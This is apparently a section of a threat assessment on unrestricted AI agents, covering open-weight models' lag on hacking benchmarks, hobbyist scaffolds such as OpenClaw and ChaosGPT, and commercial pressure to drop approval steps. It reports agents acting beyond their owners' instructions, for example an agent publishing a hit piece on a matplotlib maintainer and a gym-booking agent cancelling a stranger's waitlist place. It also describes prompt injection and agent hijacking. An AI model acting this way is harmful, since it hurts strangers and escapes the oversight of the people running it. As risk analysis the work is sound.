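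A model trained on another model's answers may not learn what the original refuses to write. The Decoder, a news site, offered this as an explanation for the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain little of that material, and a model trained on them could match Claude on ordinary benchmarks without learning its hacking skills. This is plausible, but it doesn't describe a lasting barrier. GLM-5.3 gained hacking skills through its own training a few weeks later, and Kimi K3's successor had largely caught up by the autumn.

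Few individuals will distil a frontier model themselves. They benefit indirectly when a company does it and then publishes the weights.

### Training from scratch

The cost of training from scratch can be estimated from the number of calculations involved. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Its figures for two closed models from 2025 are more speculative: 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At Lambert's price of roughly $100 per chip per day, the cost is

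$$\frac{5.8\times10^{24}}{0.4\times10^{15}\times 86{,}400}\times \$100 \approx \$17\text{ million}$$

for Kimi K2.5, or about 1,900 chips for three months. The same sum gives around $190 million for GPT-5 and $1.4 billion for Grok 4. These are costs for a single training run, without the failed experiments, the data or the salaries. Even the cheapest exceeds the $10 million at which Zhang's top tier of financial capacity begins.

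About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Export controls on chips are meant to preserve that gap. But new capacity is doubling every nine months, so a sum that only a large company can afford today will probably buy more computing power next year.

### How far open weights lag

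For most builders, then, the important date is when someone else publishes a good enough model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open models with earlier closed ones on two kinds of hacking test.

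The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

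The second test used simulated computer networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model when it was released.

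AISI combined these results and estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

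AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks had no defenders responding to the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so reaching step 11 on them doesn't show that a model would get as far in a well-guarded company's network. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It warned against applying the result to other abilities, and against assuming that open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that April.

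### Later tests, and why the numbers differ

Kimi K3 was released the same month and didn't fit the trend. It scored 32.2% overall on hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In one benchmark, NIST, the American standards agency, counted how often models produced the most serious kind of attack, which takes control of the target. Kimi K3 produced none in 41 attempts, while the most capable models averaged 20.

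GLM-5.3 did better a month later. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, so the person who deploys it may not fully control it either.

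The latest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new networks with stronger defences. Neither model could complete AISI's hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held", while the models anyone can download have become more capable. The result also suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro still has plenty of hacking ability, even though Moonshot said it cut hacking data.

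Other organizations have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI uses a general index that combines many benchmarks and a separate index for hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, runs its own evaluations.

| Published | Measured by | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
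| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | About 5 months |

Open models appear further behind in hacking than in general ability in Epoch AI's figures, but less far behind in CAISI's. This is partly because "hacking" covers several skills. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding known types of flaw (84.5% to 83.8%) but lost at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% to 78.0%). An index that gave more weight to finding flaws would show almost no lag.

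The lag also depends on the date it is counted back from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), summarizing the October result in *The Epoch Brief*, compare the best open model with the top closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. That puts those closed models in March or April 2026, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.3's weights had been out since August, so on that reading the lag at release was closer to 4 or 5 months, much like AISI's.

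Releases are irregular, so the gap at any one time can be far from the average. An assessor would have thought open models were far behind after looking only at Kimi K3 in July, but nearly caught up after looking at GLM-5.3 in late August. Scores for individual models are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 an index score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range extends from below the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, to above that of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

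All these measurements give the age of an ability when an open model matched it, so they can't include abilities that no open model has matched yet. When assessing agents, 4 to 7 months is a reasonable working figure for the lag in hacking, with a wider range for other abilities.

### Dating and pricing an ability

An assessor can use these figures to estimate when a new ability will become available and what it would cost to use. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, so AISI's range of 4 to 7 months predicts a match between October 2026 and January 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the match, and Moonshot scheduled the release of its weights for 4 November, about five months after Mythos 5. AISI published its range in July, so this was a test of the range, though only one.

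AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards switched off, both models broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run. No one had deliberately planted a route into that network. GPT-6 Astra was already near the top of public rankings in late October 2026. If open models continue to lag by the same amount, one could match it by about May 2027, and possibly as early as February.

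Suppose a builder then wants to run an agent 10,000 times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The future model has no price yet, so we have to use AISI's July figures instead.

| Model | One run | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $850,000 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | $460,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $11,900 |

The two open models put the project in different tiers of Zhang's scheme. An individual with savings could afford the DeepSeek bill, while the GLM bill would suit a small company or a successful criminal group. But not every run succeeds. If a run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$, the average cost per success is $c/q$. A GLM-5.2 run that worked one time in fifty would cost $2,300 per success, while a cheaper model that never finished the job would be useless.

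The builder also needs computing capacity. Ten thousand such runs use a trillion tokens, and finishing them within a month means processing about 390,000 tokens every second, far more than a home computer can handle. At that scale, the builder must use hosting companies, which might notice, or own a lot of hardware. A patient builder who needs only a few runs doesn't need either.

### The Firefox result

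In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-5.3 against recent versions of the web browser Firefox. The model used security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The attacks could have read files from a user's computer if the user merely visited a malicious page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers ran the tests offline and reported a flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

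The $1,000 is the cost of repeating something that already works. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, or at least $17,000 per version on average. It spent around another $100,000 on Google Chrome without success. A newcomer would have to pay some of those development costs unless somebody shared a working setup. The researchers don't regard the failure on Chrome as strong evidence that a better model or better prompts would also fail.

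### What a small team still needs

Most of the work of building an agent is ordinary software engineering, such as getting a model running on rented machines, writing the scaffold, connecting the tools and debugging. A coding agent can now do much of this from a plain description. In Zhang's terms, a person at tier 1 or 2 of technical sophistication can get tier 3 work done without learning to program. Even a closed model with careful safeguards can provide this help, because hardly any of these tasks would look harmful.

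AI also replaces some scarcer expertise. Turning a security fix into an attack used to depend on a small number of specialists, but Anthropic reports that this bottleneck "has largely fallen away". Given 18 recent Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview produced eight working attacks by itself. Anthropic's publicly available models could do some of the same work with their safeguards off. These findings are consistent with the one-person campaigns in Anthropic's September report.

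Research as a whole is harder to hand over to AI. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate those jobs. The Firefox project is mixed evidence. The researchers designed it to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, and GLM-5.3 diagnosed crashes and dropped unsuccessful approaches by itself, but people chose the target and built the environment. AI seems to have reduced the skill needed to carry out a project more than the skill needed to choose one and set it up.

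Computing power is harder to replace than either. Three people with excellent coding agents could perhaps write the software to train a frontier model, but they would still need thousands of chips to run it and more to test their ideas first. Further training of the kind that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 also takes many chips, though fewer. A small team can therefore assemble an unrestricted agent from published parts long before it could make those parts itself. Its agent will usually be about as good as the best open model it can afford to run.

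### Whether the lag is a useful buffer

In April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Lambert estimated that open models lag closed ones by 6 to 18 months. He called the lag "a total blessing" because it gives companies and governments time to see what a new ability does while developers can still monitor its use, and open research can continue. He also expected the best open models to fall further behind in general ability, because closed models are better at handling varied, unfamiliar work as agents. He was less sure about hacking. He thought open models might stay fairly close there, because much of hacking depends on programming, which developers can teach models with public code.

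Lambert also argued that far fewer people can run a Mythos-sized model than can download one, because a working system needs a good scaffold and expensive hardware as well as the weights. He concluded that such models would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

Events since April have weakened parts of this argument. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months barely overlaps with his range. Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which would be surprising if open models were falling further behind. A different index could still show a growing gap. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points in November, well above the 166 of the leading Google model a month earlier. The hardware argument is weaker too, since hosting companies rent out large models by the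 token and smaller ones run at home. It still holds for the very largest models, and for anyone who needs to run one privately.

On 30 October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He had made that claim because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", then followed. Lambert largely stood by his view, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. He also pointed out that an attack like the one on Firefox is only one step towards real harm, since somebody still has to get victims to visit the malicious page.

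Critics reply that attackers will use the time better than defenders. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't, so developers shouldn't release dangerous abilities openly at all. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, answers that defenders need open models as well. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI.

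How useful the lag is depends on whether people can fix the relevant weaknesses within those few months. They can clearly fix some of them. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable open models appeared. But getting a fix onto every machine takes longer than finding the flaw, and the Firefox attacks exploited that delay. Software makers can shorten it by delivering updates faster. It is much less clear what defenders would do with five months' warning if the danger is an agent that nobody can shut down.

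## Hobbyists and independent developers

Some people build agents because they are curious, want help with a chore, enjoy programming or like the attention. Few of them have much money, and hardly any want to hurt anyone. They matter to an assessment because there are many of them and they publish what they make. A scaffold one person writes over a weekend can reach every other kind of builder within days.

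### The agents of 2023

According to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023), Toran Bruce Richards, whose Edinburgh company applies video game techniques to other software, put Auto-GPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023. The user gave the agent a name, a role and some goals. Auto-GPT then prompted GPT-4 for the next action, carried it out, saved the result in a database that served as its memory, and repeated the process. It normally waited for the user's approval before each action, but a "continuous mode" setting removed that step.

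Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle who was new to GitHub, built BabyAGI to find out whether GPT-4 could run a startup by itself. The program kept a to-do list. The model worked on the first task, added new tasks based on the result, and reordered the list. Nakajima's version wrote about its tasks but did not act on them. Within a few weeks, other developers had copied the code and made versions that acted on the internet.

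These agents got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up large bills, because users paid OpenAI for every step. Most people soon gave up on them.

ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT whose maker gave it goals such as destroying humanity, dominating the world and attaining immortality. Its maker described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and ran it in continuous mode. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it searched Google for the most destructive weapon and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961. It then planned to gain power by manipulating people on Twitter, though only within the law. Futurism reports that it also tried to enlist another agent, which replied that it stood for peace. ChaosGPT told that agent to ignore its programming, but this failed.

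ChaosGPT failed because its model was far too weak to produce a workable plan for destroying humanity, and because its tools (web search, files, code and other agents) let it read about a bomb but gave it no way to obtain one. Hendrycks and colleagues say the model was GPT-4 and The Decoder says it was the older GPT-3.5, but ChaosGPT would have failed with either.

People often mistake pranks by hobbyists and independent developers for evidence of intent. The Decoder's headline calls ChaosGPT an attempt to destroy humanity, and Futurism found the human motives behind it more worrying than its results. The only evidence of those motives was the text typed into the program. The maker put the run on YouTube and gave the agent a Twitter account that followed only OpenAI, which looks much more like a joke or a provocation. Doing something costly in private, such as paying for more computing power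 after the first run failed, would be better evidence of intent.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, spent 13 years building a company that makes PDF software and left it after a reported €100 million deal in 2023. He then missed having something to build. He told an interviewer that he made what became OpenClaw because he "was annoyed that it didn't exist", and he had an AI model write it. The prototype took an hour, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). The first code appeared on GitHub on 25 November 2025. He renamed the project from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw, partly because of a dispute with Anthropic over the original name.

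OpenClaw is a scaffold that runs on the user's own computer or a rented one. Its central program, the gateway, connects a model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, so people can text their agent from a phone. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the rest of the design. The agent's memory is a set of plain text files that both the user and the agent can edit. One, SOUL.md, holds the rules for the agent's behaviour. Another, HEARTBEAT.md, specifies when the agent should connect to each application, so it can start work without waiting for a message. Users can add "skills", such as handling email or controlling the lights, from a public directory called ClawHub.

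The agent needs broad access to be useful. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists email passwords, calendar and browser data, files and the command line. Users can confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the machine, but they have to turn it on themselves.

Users also choose the model, which largely determines whether an OpenClaw agent is unrestricted. An agent that runs on Claude is subject to Anthropic's safeguards, while one that runs on an open-weight model with its refusals removed has no working limits. Most OpenClaw agents are therefore restricted, but OpenClaw supplies much of what a person would need to build one that isn't.

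It spread quickly in early 2026. By 15 February it had 10,000 code changes from 600 contributors and 196,000 GitHub stars, which are roughly bookmarks (Willison, 2026). Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents. One user said his agent had got itself a phone number overnight and called him in the morning.

### Moltbook

In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for OpenClaw agents. It soon had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, and the agents filled it with manifestos, stories about their lives and spam. Some press reports described this as a sign that human-level AI was arriving.

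Moltbook is poor evidence of what agents do by themselves. Owners' prompts and the descriptions in agents' memory files shaped many of the posts, and an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also describes a huge amount of clearly human activity on the site. The number of accounts doesn't show how many people are building agents either, since one person can register many. Moltbook did cause a practical problem by exposing millions of API keys.

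### Security problems

O'Reilly reports that researchers found 135,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed on the internet, and that strangers could have run their own code on over 15,000 of them. Researchers also found more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, some of which stole passwords.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied what users and developers reported. They filtered more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 down to 162 that raised a concrete security concern, and added 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page. They matched these reports to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found 521 instances of 59 types. Failures of access control, leaks of sensitive data and unsafe execution of code were among the most common.

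Akhond and colleagues argue that most of these problems come from how the parts of an agent combine. In one example, a user asks the agent to debug a project. The agent reads the project's settings files, which contain passwords, and repeats the passwords in its reply. Each step is reasonable by itself. They did not test whether attackers could exploit the 521 reported weaknesses. Developers had already closed 137 of the 180 issues, and Reddit users had offered 543 usable suggestions for making agents safer. Many hobbyists evidently care about security, even if the software they started with was built with little attention to it.

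Other agents of this kind have similar problems. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites tests that found significant vulnerabilities in each of six frameworks in the OpenClaw family.

Whoever hijacks an agent gets its access and can give it new goals, so a hobbyist with no bad intentions may in effect be building an agent for a criminal. Some people end up running an agent without choosing to. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how an attacker slipped a malicious package into an official update of Cline, a coding assistant. Cline then passed its authority to a second agent that the developers using it had never agreed to.

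### From weekend project to foundation

Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on servers and came close to deleting the project. On 15 February 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI. He wrote that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company but that this was "not really exciting" to him. He said he wanted to build an agent his mother could use, which would take more thought about safety.

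OpenClaw moved to a non-profit foundation in July. According to the foundation's announcement on the OpenClaw site, the code stays free for anyone to use and change, Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, and the project has its first full-time staff. The donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan, so a hobbyist's project now has the backing of a leading lab. An assessor who profiled Steinberger in December 2025 would have had to redo the profile within three months.

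The project is still active, although the excitement has faded. Version 2.0 came out at the end of August with work from 933 contributors, 569 of them new, according to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026). Version 2.0 hides passwords from the model and shows where add-ons come from, but it still leaves the sandbox off by default. Another version followed in October. TechSpot describes the remaining users as a smaller, more committed group who mostly use it for dull jobs like watching an inbox. Large companies now sell similar products, some built on OpenClaw.

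The foundation's own figure, 4.5 million new "claws" every week, gives a very different impression. That rate would produce 234 million in a year, so most of them must be short-lived, duplicates or created by automated systems. Nobody seems to have a good count of the people behind them.

### Why the same loop worked three years later

Auto-GPT and OpenClaw run much the same loop. O'Reilly points out that none of OpenClaw's parts was new, and that its memory is simpler than Auto-GPT's. Steinberger made OpenClaw more convenient by putting it in people's messaging apps, but the main difference was that by early 2026 models could link tools together and recover from their mistakes.

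Small improvements in reliability make a large difference over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. The chance of finishing is $r^{20}$, where $r$ is the chance of getting each step right. At 90% per step the agent finishes 12% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a scaffold that seemed like a toy could become useful without anyone improving it.

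The failure of hobbyists' early agents therefore does not show that hobbyists are harmless. Futurism found it "refreshing" to see ChaosGPT come up so short, but its failure reflected the limits of the models available in April 2023, and the same design would work much better with a current one. Also in April 2023, the investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that hobbyists might one day run such agents on free models as capable as GPT-4. They now can, so an assessor should judge an amateur project by what it would do with the best model its users can get.

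### Two cases of harm

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined the change because the project requires human contributors. The agent then researched him and published an 1,100-word blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping".

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously some days later. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of Shambaugh's account, quotes the explanation at length. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether one could contribute to scientific software. The agent set its own reminders, found projects, wrote code and answered comments. The operator mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack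 or reading it before it was published.

Nobody had used a jailbreak. The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included rules to have strong opinions, not back down and not be an asshole. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without instructions, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had been posing as an agent. He thought it most likely that the operator had written some of the file, the agent had edited it further, and nobody was watching closely.

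The operator's response to the harm reveals more than the stated motive. After hearing about the negative reaction, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the post went up. This suggests that the operator hadn't foreseen the harm but was willing to tolerate it once it had happened to someone else.

The consequences for the operator were slight. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account became inactive. The AI Incident Database still lists the person who deployed the agent as unknown. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's identity but kept them private because he didn't want a witch hunt. None of the reports mentions a lawsuit or a fine. Shambaugh fared worse. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that about a quarter of commenters took the agent's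 side, and some press coverage attributed quotations to him that an AI had invented.

The second case is from August. Andrew, who works at an Australian AI company, asked his OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. It found a flaw that let it book further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on a waitlist, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had tested the idea by cancelling the place of the first person on the waitlist, so he was now third (Schneier, 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*). Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, calls this Australia's first known autonomous cyber attack.

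The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6, as Willison notes, so a closed model's safeguards didn't prevent the damage. The request looked harmless, and the damage came from how the agent carried it out. Reports mention no penalty for Andrew. Some of Schneier's readers doubted the story because it came from someone in the AI business, and I consider it weaker evidence than the Rathbun case, where the blog post and the code request were public.

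Two cases aren't enough to tell how often such things happen. Most agents do nothing newsworthy, and some are helpful. Kip, an OpenClaw agent that Ben Welsh runs on a Raspberry Pi (a cheap, tiny computer), was doing the same kind of work as MJ Rathbun when it had a small repair accepted into OpenClaw itself in September, according to Kip's *The Clawtributor* (2026). But even a low rate of harm adds up across many agents. If 100,000 people ran agents with little supervision, and each agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming a stranger each month, they would harm about 100 strangers a month without anyone intending it.

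### What restrains them

Model providers have the most direct control over hobbyists' agents. The Rathbun operator weakened that control by switching between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Running a model at home removes that control altogether. During setup, OpenClaw 2.0 looks for models already installed on the user's machine, and both AMD and Nvidia have published guides to running OpenClaw on their hardware.

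Platforms such as GitHub can suspend an agent's account, but usually only after the agent has caused trouble. They can't do much about the scaffold. If GitHub deleted OpenClaw, people would still have their copies, and independent versions already exist. One of these, ZeroClaw, works with more than 70 model providers and has about 33,000 stars, according to OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw*.

Concern for reputation is an effective restraint on developers who use their own names, but not on anonymous operators, who have no reputation to lose. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, had a public standing to protect, and the project arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to scan the skills on ClawHub. But the prospect of recognition also gives developers a reason to release software early. Steinberger received job offers from two of the world's largest AI developers because of OpenClaw's popularity,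 while its security was still poor.

Liability and criminal law have had little visible effect so far. It isn't settled who is responsible when an agent does something its owner didn't ask for, even if the owner is a rich company. In October 2026, four months after an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare system, VicNews published an opinion piece titled *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?*

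Hobbyists should be fairly easy to deter because they gain so little. Suppose someone values the fun of running an agent at $200 and would see a lawsuit as a $5,000 loss. By Becker's formula, a 4% chance of being sued would be enough to stop them. An anonymous operator's real chance of being sued is probably far lower, but a modest inconvenience might deter them just as well. Many people will keep the default settings, so the developers of a popular scaffold may have more influence over this group than a legislature does.

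A sandbox mainly protects the agent's owner. MJ Rathbun ran in one, with its own accounts, which kept the operator's data safe but did not protect Shambaugh. Requiring a person to approve anything the agent publishes or cancels would protect strangers better, provided the owner reads the requests. A determined person can remove this check, but lone hackers are more likely than hobbyists to be that determined.

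Ordinary users and the developers who supply them differ in nearly every respect, so the profile needs a separate column for each. The tiers are Zhang's, and the other entries are judgements based on a small number of cases.

| Part | Ordinary user | Lead developer of a popular project |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Tier 1–2, with a scaffold someone else wrote | Tier 3 |
| Money | Tier 1–2 | Up to tier 3; Steinberger's losses would have reached $120,000 over a year |
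| Organization | One person | One person at first, then hundreds of volunteers |
| Motive | Convenience, curiosity | Fun, influence, recognition |
| Attitude to harm | Mostly hasn't foreseen it; a few accept it once it happens | Knows of the security risks and accepts some of them |
| Deterrability by punishment | Low if anonymous, otherwise moderate | Moderate to high; has a name, an employer or donors to lose |
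| Deterrability by denial | High through default settings and hosted models, low once an open model runs at home | Low once the code is public |

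## Startups and companies that compete on autonomy

Companies that sell AI agents may remove restrictions because each one makes the agent slower or less useful, and a competitor may be willing to do without it. Most of these companies have reputations to protect, and hardly any want their products to hurt people. Their motive is usually sales, though a few startups also have ideological reasons. One is Conway Research, which builds agents meant to earn enough to cover their own running costs.

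### What a restriction costs the seller

An agent saves its user time only while it works without them. If booking a trip requires six approvals and the user takes 20 minutes on average to notice each request, the booking takes two hours longer, although the six decisions take perhaps a minute in total. The delay is worse for an agent that starts work by itself. According to xAI, when its Grok Bot asks for approval during work that began without the user, the request expires after about ten minutes, so an overnight job can stall at the first step that needs approval.

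Companies increasingly sell agents on their ability to work without interruptions. Simo wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, while running OpenAI's applications business, that most agents still had to be told what to do. She argued that the breakthrough would be assistants that help "without waiting for you to prompt them", as wealthy people's assistants do.

Approvals also protect people less than they seem to. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, an automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers caught, so a company can honestly argue that replacing approval prompts with a good check makes an agent safer. But a good check costs money to build, and customers can't tell how good it is. A startup that drops the prompts and builds a poor check, or none, offers the same convenience for less.

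Refusals also lose customers. A security tester whose legitimate request is refused by a closed model can switch to an open-weight model the same day. But customers who want help with crimes are few and bring a lot of trouble, so companies have much less to gain from an agent that accepts any goal than from one that doesn't ask permission. Commercial pressure therefore mainly pushes companies to remove the need for permission, which is the first of the two limits that define an unrestricted agent.

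### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) showed how competition can make developers skimp on safety even though a disaster would hurt all of them. In the paper's model, $n$ teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

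A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is $1 - e$, where $e$ is the "enmity" between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by $\mu$, and winning is worth $e \times s$ more to the team than losing. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice, these two effects balance:

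$$\frac{e\,s}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{n\,e} \quad\text{(or 1, if that is smaller)}$$

With $\mu = 1$, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Teams | Moderate enmity ($e = 0.5$) | Full enmity ($e = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |

Adding a third competitor turns a safe race into one with a one-in-three chance of disaster. A larger $\mu$ reduces the danger because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on corner-cutting.

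If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, $d$, over the second team. The second team will cut its own precautions to overtake whenever that leaves it better off than letting the leader win, so the leader has to lower its safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile. That point is $s = d/e$, where $s$ is the leader's safety level and $e$ is the enmity between the teams. With moderate enmity ($e = 0.5$), a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

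Knowing more about each other therefore makes the teams less safe overall, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Two teams with moderate enmity take full precautions when they know nothing, but if they can see each other's capabilities, the average risk is about 42%. Agent companies can see a lot of each other's capabilities because they use each other's products and read the same benchmark scores.

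The model describes one race with one prize, whereas several companies can sell agents at once and revise them every month. Safety in the model only slows a team down. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, one reader argued that developers will need to make AI safe in some respects for it to work in the real world at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Accounting for either would make the race look less dangerous. But the model also omits a source of danger, because it counts only the winner's precautions, and an agent from the fourth-best company can also do damage.

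### Dots, Muse and Instinct

If companies compete on autonomy in the market for consumer agents, restrictions should loosen as rivals arrive. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI followed with Dots three weeks later. Each agent runs in its company's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Dots at launch. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the controls on Dots, and Meta (2026) lists those on Muse.

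| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Work it starts by itself | Background research, with tools that can read but not change things | Suggestions, and lower-risk tasks the user has already authorized |
| Purchases | Waits for approval | Waits for approval |
| Emails | Depends on the user's permissions and rules | Checks with the user first |
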